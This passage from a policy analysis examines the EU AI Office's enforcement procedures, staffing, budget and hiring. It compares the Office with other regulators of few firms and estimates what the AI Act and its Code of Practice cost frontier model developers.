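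If the tests confirm the suspicion, the Office can ask the developer to fix the problem, and in the worst case to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compared this to EU competition law, where companies often settle this way. A settlement avoids a long legal fight, but engineers still have to judge whether the promised safeguard would work and later check whether the developer kept its promise. If it didn't, the Commission can reopen the case.

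Before fining the developer, the Commission would open formal proceedings, if it hadn't already, and send the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes of evidence. Case handlers, usually lawyers, would write the findings and address every point in the reply. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on a first look at the evidence.

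The developer also has a right to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may contain another company's secrets, for example if the Office compared the model with a competitor's. Officials would then have to decide, document by document, whether the developer's need to see the material outweighs the harm to the competitor. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read everything under a confidentiality agreement, but its own employees see a redacted version. A company that objects to disclosure gets at least a week's notice before the Commission releases its documents. Handling the file takes lawyers and clerks many hours but requires little knowledge of AI.

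The Commission then sets the fine, which requires staff who can read company accounts, and the developer can challenge it at the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts the five-year period, up to ten years in all, and the period is paused while the court considers the case. The Office may therefore need an engineer to explain a test to judges years after running it, which is difficult if the engineer has left to join a lab.

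The earlier formula for a regulator's budget left out the cost of this procedure, which is the number of cases multiplied by the cost of each. If a case occupied ten people for two years, an invented but modest figure, it would take 20 years of staff time. Having few developers does not make each case cheaper, and may make it more expensive because the biggest developers can afford to fight every step.

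### How many people work there

Sources published in 2026 give headcounts for the Office ranging from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different groups.

The highest staff figure, more than 140, covers the whole Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, gave it to the European Parliament in mid-2026 and said that over 40 of those staff were in the AI Safety unit. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units, only two of which mainly regulate: AI Safety, and Regulation and Compliance. The other four work on subjects such as robotics, health and innovation policy.

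Those two regulating units had 71 people between them at the end of July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, so about half of the Office works on something else. In late 2024, a commentary in European Business Review had already complained that although the Commission had promised 80 additional staff to implement the AI Act, the staff count seemed to include people doing international coordination and other work.

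The lowest figure, 36, comes from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and refers to the unit that evaluates models. Virkkunen had earlier said "over 40". The unit may have shrunk slightly, or one count may include people on loan or temporary staff whom the other leaves out. In September the *New York Times* put the AI Safety unit at about 40, as Uuk (2026) relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. So the unit has roughly 40 people, which leaves 30 to 35 in Regulation and Compliance.

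| Date | Whole Office | AI Safety unit | Both regulating units | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | more than 140 | over 40 | | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | | 36 | | Stan |
| End of July 2026 | | | 71 | Politis |
| September 2026 | | about 40 | | Uuk |

Politis reported that the Commission had also advertised contract posts in the two regulating units and expected about 40 positions to become available during 2027. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described the Office as expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies, which implied that they would start soon. These are almost certainly the same posts, so adding the two figures would count them twice. The 2027 date is more believable because the deadline for applications was 8 September 2026, according to Nair. If the Commission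 fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI counted 12 developers with models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the AI Safety unit has about three people for each. Those staff also have to build tests, run evaluations and work on any enforcement cases.

### What the Office costs

The Office's budget is harder to determine than AISI's because the Office is part of a larger department. One figure, €46.5 million (about $55 million), comes from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and appeared in Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article compared it with AISI's initial £100 million but did not give the period it covers, so it may not be an annual budget.

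Transformer found recent job postings at the Office offering salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. At the middle of that range, and with IFP's multiplier of 1.8 for benefits and overheads, one employee would cost about $157,500 a year. The 71 people in the regulating units would then cost about $11 million a year, and all 140 staff about $22 million. These figures are rough because the multiplier comes from an American agency, and they leave out computing, outside experts and court costs. Even so, the EU probably spends much less on the people who regulate frontier developers than the roughly $80 million a year that Britain spends on an institute with no powers over those developers.

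### Why hiring was slow

In autumn 2025, Transformer's article described several obstacles to recruitment. Salaries were good by European standards, and EU staff pay little tax on them, but technical workers at top AI companies could easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales left little room to compete. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

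The Office also had fewer candidates to choose from than AISI, because its staff have to be EU citizens. Baneth thought there was an unwritten political wish to balance staff among the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the pool of European AI experts was very small, and those in demand often moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

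The Office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. At least two staff members had left for AISI that year. But the Office had also made some strong hires, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

The Commission has since filled the adviser's post. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, August 2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 20 months after applications closed. The announcement did not mention a head for the safety unit. The Scientific Panel has also started work, so the Office now gets some help from experts who don't want to move to Brussels or join the civil service.

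The other obstacles seem largely unchanged. Nothing suggests that the Commission has raised its pay scales or dropped the citizenship rule, and the new posts are on contracts, which may put off people with permanent jobs. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Because of departures and delays, it had grown by less than half that number by mid-2026, to just over 140.

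The pay scale is a harder problem than money, as it is in Washington. Doubling the salary of everyone in the two regulating units would cost roughly $6 million a year before overheads, a tiny sum for the EU.

### The first months of enforcement

The rules of procedure took effect on 10 August 2026, two weeks before the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, thought the requests were less simple than their heading, "Simple request for information", suggested. He concluded from the questions that the Office expected every provider to have checked whether its model counts as GPAI and whether it poses systemic risk, written the required documents, and appointed a representative. He thought it also expected them to have either signed the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the Act, or found another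 way to do what its three chapters require. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

Virkkunen gave Euractiv more detail about the questions but didn't name the companies. The safety questions went to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been talking closely with others. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

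More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had either not published the summary of their training data that the Act requires or not replied to the Office's informal questions. Huxiu's figure of more than 30 providers therefore seems to describe the copyright requests, with a smaller group facing questions about safety. Copyright requests suit an office with few engineers because a lawyer can check whether a company has published a summary, while judging whether a model is secure against theft takes a specialist.

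Formal powers have been useful where voluntary disclosure fell short. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents with AI agents after finding the companies' own documents insufficient. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases".

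The Office also opened three channels for outsiders to report information. Anyone can use a complaint tool to report an AI system that the Office supervises, and people who work with AI companies can use a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on another provider's model can complain about that provider through a separate channel. They must email a signed form that explains why they qualify, gives reasons for the complaint and includes enough information to assess it, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Complaints can be in any official EU language. If a complaint from one of these companies leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing the case.

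The Office can use these channels to learn things that a developer wouldn't volunteer, and they cost little to set up. Reading the complaints costs more, and the Office can't control how many arrive, though the signed form should discourage frivolous complaints.

By early December 2026 the Office had not fined anybody. It is too soon to count this as failure. Christoph looked at the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose rules for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

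### More work from the Digital Omnibus

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the law gave the Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a GPAI model when the same company makes both. One example is a chatbot made by the company that trained its underlying model. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

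The change spares a company from answering to 27 national authorities about one product, and the same officials now oversee both the model and the product. But it gives the Office more work, even though the number of developers stays the same. A company may build a chatbot, a coding tool and a search product on one model, and the Office now has to check each of them against rules such as the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The Office also enforces the ban on certain harmful AI practices for these systems. In December 2026 the Omnibus extended that ban to systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or sexual images of children.

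The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product. The Office will have to help national authorities with those rules when they take effect, at about the time it is training its newest recruits.

### Is the Office too small?

Pour Demain, a think tank, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030. Christoph, who reported the proposal, agreed that the Office had too few resources for its duties. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. According to Uuk, Voss complained in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

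Pour Demain's figure of 160 covers only the supervision of GPAI models, whereas the 160 people the Office hoped to employ by the end of 2025 included all its staff. Pour Demain's figure is best compared with the 71 people in the two regulating units, some of whom work on other parts of the Act.

IFP's estimate for the American centre, which enforces nothing, included about 109 specialists to build tests, run them and monitor the field. A European regulator that did all of this itself would have about 51 of its 160 people left for dialogues with companies, legal work, enforcement cases and management, which seems tight. AISI, which also brings no enforcement cases, said publicly in August 2025 that it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer.

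The Commission has not published a direct answer to Pour Demain. The closest thing is Virkkunen's reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. Besides the staff numbers, she cited help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and said that requests for information and model access would become binding in August. She did not estimate how many people the job takes.

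The Commission's way of working is a better argument for a small office. It starts with dialogue, and in its guidelines it promises more trust to companies that sign the Code of Practice, while others, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information. Developers do most of the testing, and officials check it. If the Office can also borrow tests from AISI and bring in outside experts, it needs far fewer than 109 specialists for that work. But staff still have to notice when a company's report is wrong, and three people per developer will struggle to do that while also preparing a case against one of the developers.

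A larger staff would not solve all of the Office's problems. According to Uuk's summary, the *New York Times* reported that staffing and budget limits were hampering enforcement. It also reported that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the Office could act on one of the summer's incidents.

The cost of growing would be small, using the same estimate of $157,500 per person.

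| Staff | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two regulating units, July 2026 | 71 | $11.2M |
| With the 40 new posts | 111 | $17.5M |
| Pour Demain's proposal | 160 | $25.2M |
| Voss's proposal | 200 | $31.5M |

Time is the tighter limit. If the Commission fills all its new posts by the end of 2027, it will need another 49 people to reach 160 by the end of 2030, or about 16 a year. The whole Office grew by about 15 people between autumn 2025 and mid-2026, so the target looks reachable if the two regulating units get nearly all the new staff and the labs don't hire them away.

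## What other regulators of few firms cost, and who pays

The AI bodies are new, so their budgets are a weak guide to what supervision costs once it is running. Older regulators have overseen small groups of large, complicated firms for years and publish their accounts. Three useful comparisons are the European Commission for online platforms, the European Central Bank (ECB) for banks, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors.

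### What three regulators spend on each firm

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission supervises them from the same department that houses the AI Office. It had designated 24 of these services at the end of 2025. Google ran five, and Meta and Microsoft ran two each, so the 24 belonged to about 18 companies.

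The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of this supervision in 2025 at €42.6 million and its staff at about 138 full-time equivalents. That year the Commission sent companies more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings, issued seven sets of preliminary findings and fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law. The fine came more than two years after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms.

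Only half of the €42.6 million went on staff. The rest paid for other expenses, including IT systems, outside contractors and a €5 million agreement with the EU's intellectual property agency for its expertise. Including these expenses, each full-time post cost about €308,000. At that rate, the 71 people in the AI Office's two regulating units would cost about €22 million ($26 million) a year, more than double the $11 million estimate based on pay and overheads alone.

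The Commission expected to spend €58.2 million in 2025 but spent €15.7 million less. It recruited 80 people that year, later than planned. The companies had already paid for those posts through a fee, so a lack of money didn't cause the delay.

In January 2025 the ECB directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, 113 groups in all, and it spent €659.0 million on them that year. On-site inspections alone cost more than €100 million. A joint team of ECB staff and national supervisors watches each bank. National authorities pay their own members of these teams, so the full cost per bank is higher than the ECB's accounts show.

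The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants and stations inspectors at each one. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) allocates $682.4 million of the agency's $971.5 million budget to 95 operating power reactors. Its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists 1,380 of the agency's 2,802 full-time posts as work on operating reactors. A little over twenty companies run those reactors, so regulating them costs around $30 million per company.

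| Regulator | Cost | Staff | Supervised | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (DSA), 2025 | €42.6M ($50M) | 138 | 24 services, about 18 companies | $2.1M per service, $2.8M per company |
| ECB, largest banks, 2025 | €659.0M ($778M) | over 1,000, plus national staff | 113 banking groups | $6.9M |
| NRC, power reactors, fiscal year 2026 | $682.4M | 1,380, plus support staff | 95 reactors | $7.2M |

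The dollar figures use a rate of $1.18 to the euro. Supervising the 12 developers that Epoch AI counted would cost about $33 million a year at the cost per company under the DSA, or about $86 million at the NRC's cost per reactor.

The regulator with the fewest firms also has the lowest cost per firm. If all three did the same work, the formula from the first section would predict the reverse, because a small group has fewer firms to share the fixed cost. But the Commission mostly reads documents and asks questions, while the ECB and the NRC send people into the firms. How closely a regulator watches each firm seems to matter more than how many firms it has, although three cases are too few to be sure.

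The fixed costs are still large. The ECB spent €659.0 million on its largest banks. Of that, €346.3 million went on supervising them directly, or about €3.1 million each, and the other €313 million was their share of work such as legal services, statistics and policy. If the ECB supervised only 12 of these banks and its shared work cost the same, it would spend about €350 million, or €29 million per bank. Cutting the number of banks by nine tenths would then save only about half the money. The €350 million is an upper limit, since some shared work would shrink with the number of banks.

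The same thing is happening at the NRC. Resignations cut the hours its technical staff can work by about 9% in 2026, while the costs behind its hourly rate fell by only 3%, so it raised the rate it charges companies from $318 to $337. Less than half of that rate pays for the staff who do the work, and the rest covers support and administration.

### How good a guide each one is

The DSA is the closest match to the AI Office. The pay scales and legal procedures are the same, and Google and Meta answer to the Commission under both laws. In August 2026 the Commission also classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026), so OpenAI has to meet the strictest DSA duties by January 2027, including rules on removing illegal content (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*,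 2026). But DSA officials deal mainly with how companies run services that the public can already see. Finding out whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon, which DSA officials don't have to do, takes scarcer staff and more secure computers, so the DSA figure is probably too low for frontier AI.

Bank supervision also resembles AI supervision in that a bank's weaknesses, like an AI model's abilities, are hard to judge from outside. They lie in its loan books and internal models, so supervisors need constant access to confidential material. But bank supervisors have common accounting rules, standard reports and decades of experience with bank failures. AI regulators have little of this and would have to pay to develop it. They may have less to check, though, because a bank has thousands of borrowers and trading positions, while a frontier developer may have only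 a few important models.

The NRC is the best example of a regulator whose main job is preventing a rare disaster. It must approve a nuclear plant before the plant can operate. Unlike AI, a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, so the NRC's staff can use the same knowledge for decades. An AI regulator would have no physical plant to inspect, but its experts would have to relearn part of their job with every generation of models. The NRC's budget is falling. It has asked for $892.3 million and 2,606 posts for 2027, partly because it expects to license and oversee reactors more efficiently. A new regulator can't find savings like these yet because it has no established routines to streamline.

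### How fees move the bill to the firms

Taxpayers fund the British and American testing institutes, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 set no supervisory fee for the makers of general-purpose models. Banks pay the full cost of the ECB's supervision. The ECB's *Total annual fees* explains that the ECB calculates the charge after the end of the year, based on what it spent. For the largest banks, the fee is only 0.19% of their administrative expenses and depreciation. The NRC recovers about 84% of its budget from the firms it oversees, through a fixed annual fee for each reactor and hourly charges for services such as reviewing a licence application.

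The DSA fee is the most relevant model for AI because it applies to a small group of technology companies of very different sizes. Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost the next year, then divides the sum by the number of users:

basic fee = estimated cost × the company's users ÷ the users of all supervised services

A company with several services adds up their users, so somebody who uses both Facebook and Instagram counts twice. The fee can't exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous year, so a company that made a loss pays nothing. The Commission adds whatever this cap leaves unpaid to the other companies' bills, again in proportion to users, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023).

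The table gives an invented example in which supervision costs €50 million.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 million | 200 million | 100 million |
| Worldwide net income | €100 billion | loss | €12 billion |
| Basic fee | €20 million | €20 million | €10 million |
| Maximum fee (0.05%) | €50 million | nothing | €6 million |
| Final fee | €44 million | nothing | €6 million |

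Companies A and B each have 40% of the users and take the same amount of work to supervise, but A pays 88% of the bill and B pays nothing.

The Commission defended this result in 2023. It said the cap is based on a company's general ability to pay, so that the fee can't threaten its survival, and that using the whole group's profit stops a company from avoiding the fee by moving income to a subsidiary. The method also spares non-profit services such as Wikipedia. It would work less well for frontier AI, where some of the biggest developers have lost billions of dollars a year while investing in their next models. OpenAI is now subject to the DSA fee because of ChatGPT, but it will owe nothing for any year that follows a loss. Google and Meta, which are very profitable, would cover its share.

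Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court, arguing that the method was flawed and produced disproportionate charges, according to InnovationAus' *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set those fees, but on a narrower ground. The Commission had put its common method for counting users in the annex to each decision. The court held that such an essential part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, a more formal kind of EU rule, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Digital Services Act* (2025).

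The victory changed little for the companies. The court found no error in requiring them to pay for 2023, and it kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments become final so that the Commission could correct the procedure. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the court also accepted that the Commission may use a common method to count users.

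In March 2026 both judgments were under appeal, and the Commission had 11 fee cases pending in all, involving services owned by Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat. The fees are small for companies of this size. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Every company still paid its latest fee on time, so the lawsuits have created legal work for the Commission but haven't cut off its income.

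Regulators don't always charge the firms they oversee, even when a law covers very few. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms, applies to seven companies. Germany and some members of the European Parliament wanted those companies to pay for the law's enforcement, but in July 2025 the Commission said it had no plans to charge them, according to Profit's *EU drops plan to levy oversight fees on big tech* (2025).

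A fee is also less stable when few companies pay it. When the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to the NRC's list of operating reactors, the regulator could divide the annual charge among 95 reactors instead of 94, which saved each of the others about $60,000. If one of five equal payers left, the other four would each pay 25% more. Sharing the cost by revenue or number of users reduces the increase for small companies but leaves the regulator dependent on one or two large ones. That could increase the risk of regulatory capture, unless the law fixes the fee and the regulator can't negotiate it.

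### California's proposed commission

In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's Director of Finance expected a proposed ballot initiative to cost the state "tens of millions of dollars annually". The initiative was to create a California AI Safety Commission specifically to regulate frontier developers.

The commission would have had much stronger powers than the AI Office. Seven appointed members would have registered frontier AI companies, reviewed their plans for preventing harm and certified them every year. They could have audited companies, issued emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delayed an increase in a system's abilities. Fines could have reached 20% of a company's revenue in California, and executives could have gone to prison for some deliberate violations. The estimate covered salaries, technical experts, investigations and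 enforcement, and included a warning about extra work for the courts and the state's Department of Justice.

The companies would have paid nearly all of the cost. The initiative proposed a registration fee, then an annual charge of up to 0.5% of each company's California revenue or, in some cases, a charge based on its research spending in the state. The state could have lent the commission up to $10 million to get started. At the maximum rate, companies with a combined $10 billion of California revenue would have paid $50 million a year. Because the charge depended on revenue, a developer that was losing money would still have paid, unlike under the DSA.

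Fines would also have gone to the commission, which is a weaker part of the design because a regulator that keeps its fines has a financial reason to impose them, and its income rises and falls with its cases. The ECB, by contrast, collected €28.5 million in penalties in 2025 but did not use them to reduce the fees that banks pay for supervision.

The analysts did not turn "tens of millions" into a budget, and couldn't have done so with much confidence, because they did not know how many companies the commission would regulate, how it would use its powers or which of those powers courts would uphold. They also left open whether companies would move research out of California, which would reduce the state's tax revenue. Their figure covered only the government's costs, not what developers would spend on complying.

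The initiative needed valid signatures from at least 546,651 registered voters to reach the ballot. There is no sign that it got them or appeared on the November 2026 ballot, so the commission seems to have remained a proposal.

### Letting the firm check itself

A regulator can keep its own costs down by having the firm do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this on a large scale when it certifies aircraft. It authorises a manufacturer to appoint some of its own employees to act on the FAA's behalf. These employees review designs and test results and certify that parts of an aircraft meet the FAA's safety rules, while the manufacturer continues to pay them.

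In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. At Boeing, roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 company employees who did some of this work on the agency's behalf.

Elwell was testifying because two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control.

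The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first delegated to Boeing about a third of the plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing presented MCAS as a change to an existing system, then gave the software about four times as much power to move the tail at low speed. Key FAA certification engineers did not know about that increase when they considered the system's safety.

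A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few experienced engineers, and Boeing employees who acted for the agency showed signs of undue pressure. In its final report in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents, all of whom acted for the FAA, reported undue pressure.

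The inquiries didn't conclude that the FAA should stop delegating. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was effective and had helped make American aviation very safe. Delegation also gives the regulator access to engineers it couldn't afford to hire. But the FAA failed to identify which decisions it needed to make itself, and it needed its own experts to identify them.

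The crashes also cost far more than the FAA had saved. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, about ten times the extra annual spending Elwell had described. Nobody can show that the FAA would have caught the fault by doing all the work itself, especially if Boeing had still withheld information. But the FAA saved money every year, while passengers, airlines and Boeing's shareholders bore the cost of the failure.

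AI regulators already rely on developers' own tests, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's, but they have less to check the results against. The FAA had detailed technical rules and decades of accident reports, while the standards for testing frontier models are new and keep changing. The developers' employees who run the tests also lack the formal duty to a regulator that Boeing's appointed employees had to the FAA.

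In December 2020, Congress tightened the aviation system by requiring the FAA to approve the employees a manufacturer appoints and banning companies from interfering with their work. The FAA had already taken back the final safety check of each new 737 MAX in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. It did not let Boeing resume any of these checks until September 2025, when the company and the agency began taking alternate weeks. Until then, the FAA needed enough inspectors of its own to do the work.

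## What the EU rules cost model developers

The AI Office leaves most of the testing to developers, so they pay much of the cost of the EU's rules.

### What the AI Act requires

Every provider of a GPAI model has to comply with Article 53 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, keep that documentation up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting copyright holders' notices opting out of data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training data, using a template from the AI Office.

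A provider that releases a model's weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to write the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus did not change these duties.

Most of this is paperwork that a few lawyers and engineers can do. The training-data summary may cost more than the staff time needed to write it, because copyright holders can use it as evidence for a lawsuit. That might help explain why some of the companies the AI Office questioned about copyright in August 2026 hadn't published one.

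*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four more duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so its wording alone doesn't settle whether a developer would need five extra people or five hundred.

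### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary GPAI Code of Practice supplies the detail of the EU rules. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Most of the cost comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers only models with systemic risk. The chapter sets out what a developer should do before and after releasing such a model.

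Before the release, the company needs a safety and security framework that defines levels of risk, describes the safeguards the company would add at each level, and forecasts when its models will reach the next level. The company sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office and reviews the framework at least once a year.

The company then assesses the model for at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale hacking, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers should have a PhD, three years of relevant work or a similar record. They should also have enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 working days. They have to try as hard as a real attacker would to get dangerous help from the model.

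Outside evaluators have to test the model too. The company can skip this step only if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The company then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, justifying its decision to release the model. The report includes the results of every relevant test, with at least five random samples of the model's output from each. If the company judges the risks unacceptable, it can't release the model until it has reduced them.

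After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives independent researchers free access to it, including to a version with few safeguards. If the model is among its most capable, the company normally has to update the report every six months. It has two days to report an incident in which the model helped cause a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

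The company must continuously protect the model's weights from theft by insiders and by a group comparable to ten professional hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million. The listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks and frequent mock attacks. The company can drop these protections if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months. If the gap is similar for other abilities, the security duty may last less than a year for many models.

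The leading labs already did a lot of this before the Code existed, and only the rest counts as compliance cost.

| Task | What the leading labs did before the Code | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Several had published one | Forecasts, a yearly review, an unredacted copy for the AI Office |
| Internal testing | Routine for major releases | Minimum standards for testers, time and methods; all four risks |
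| Outside evaluation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used it, often with limited access | A general duty, with fuller access |
| Model report | Public summaries of test results | A detailed justification, sample outputs, regular updates |
| Security | Some protection, hard to verify from outside | A defined level of protection and a list of measures |
| Incident reports | Mostly voluntary | Fixed deadlines and a regulator to report to |

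The Code borrows from company practice, which keeps the extra cost down. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for responsible AI, complained in *GPAI Code of Practice* that the final text leaned heavily on what companies already did, which it saw as a weakness in how the Code protects the public. A developer can also write one framework for several purposes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the Code's requirements with elements of existing company policies and of a Californian law.

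*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what developers disclose, gives some evidence of the Code's early effect. The Code had begun to change what companies disclosed, but it was too soon for it to have changed how much they disclosed. One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code, so he isn't a neutral judge. None of the indexed companies based outside Europe and the United States had signed the Code.

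### The Future Society's estimate

The most detailed public estimate of what the GPAI rules cost dates from 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the final text. The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, put the cost of complying at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model.

The calculation for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP starts with an extra internal evaluation team of five people who work for four months. Three are operations and legal officers paid €200,000 a year, and two are researchers paid about €425,000, the highest salary The Future Society found in a job advertisement for such work. Four months of their pay comes to about €483,000.

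The next cost is an outside evaluation, at about €92,000. That covers ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in other fees, and a month's work by one and a half of the developer's own staff. The Future Society assumed that half of the models this size would fail and need a second evaluation, so a developer would pay €138,000 on average.

The last item is €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, meaning written procedures to make sure the company follows the rules. The three items total €981,000.

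The Future Society compared the cost of compliance with €234 million of investment: €135 million for AI chips, €58 million for other hardware, €41 million for a year of staff costs, and less than €1 million for energy. Compliance costs 0.42% of that total.

| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
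| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82M | €0.98M | €1.41M |
| Investment in the model | €61M | €234M | €1,993M |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

Compliance costs fall as a share of investment because investment grows about 33-fold between the smallest and the largest model, while compliance costs grow by only 72%. If the estimate is roughly right, the rules burden the companies with the most dangerous models least, relative to what they invest.

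### What the estimate got wrong

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as the cost of a model. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, arguing that raising this money is the real obstacle for a developer. But the developer keeps the hardware and can train other models on it. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chip time alone at about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run, and a European Commission Q&A page puts the cost of training at that threshold in the tens of millions. The same compliance cost is about 15% of $7 million. Neither percentage is wrong, but anyone quoting 0.42% should say it is a share of the cost of a whole computing cluster.

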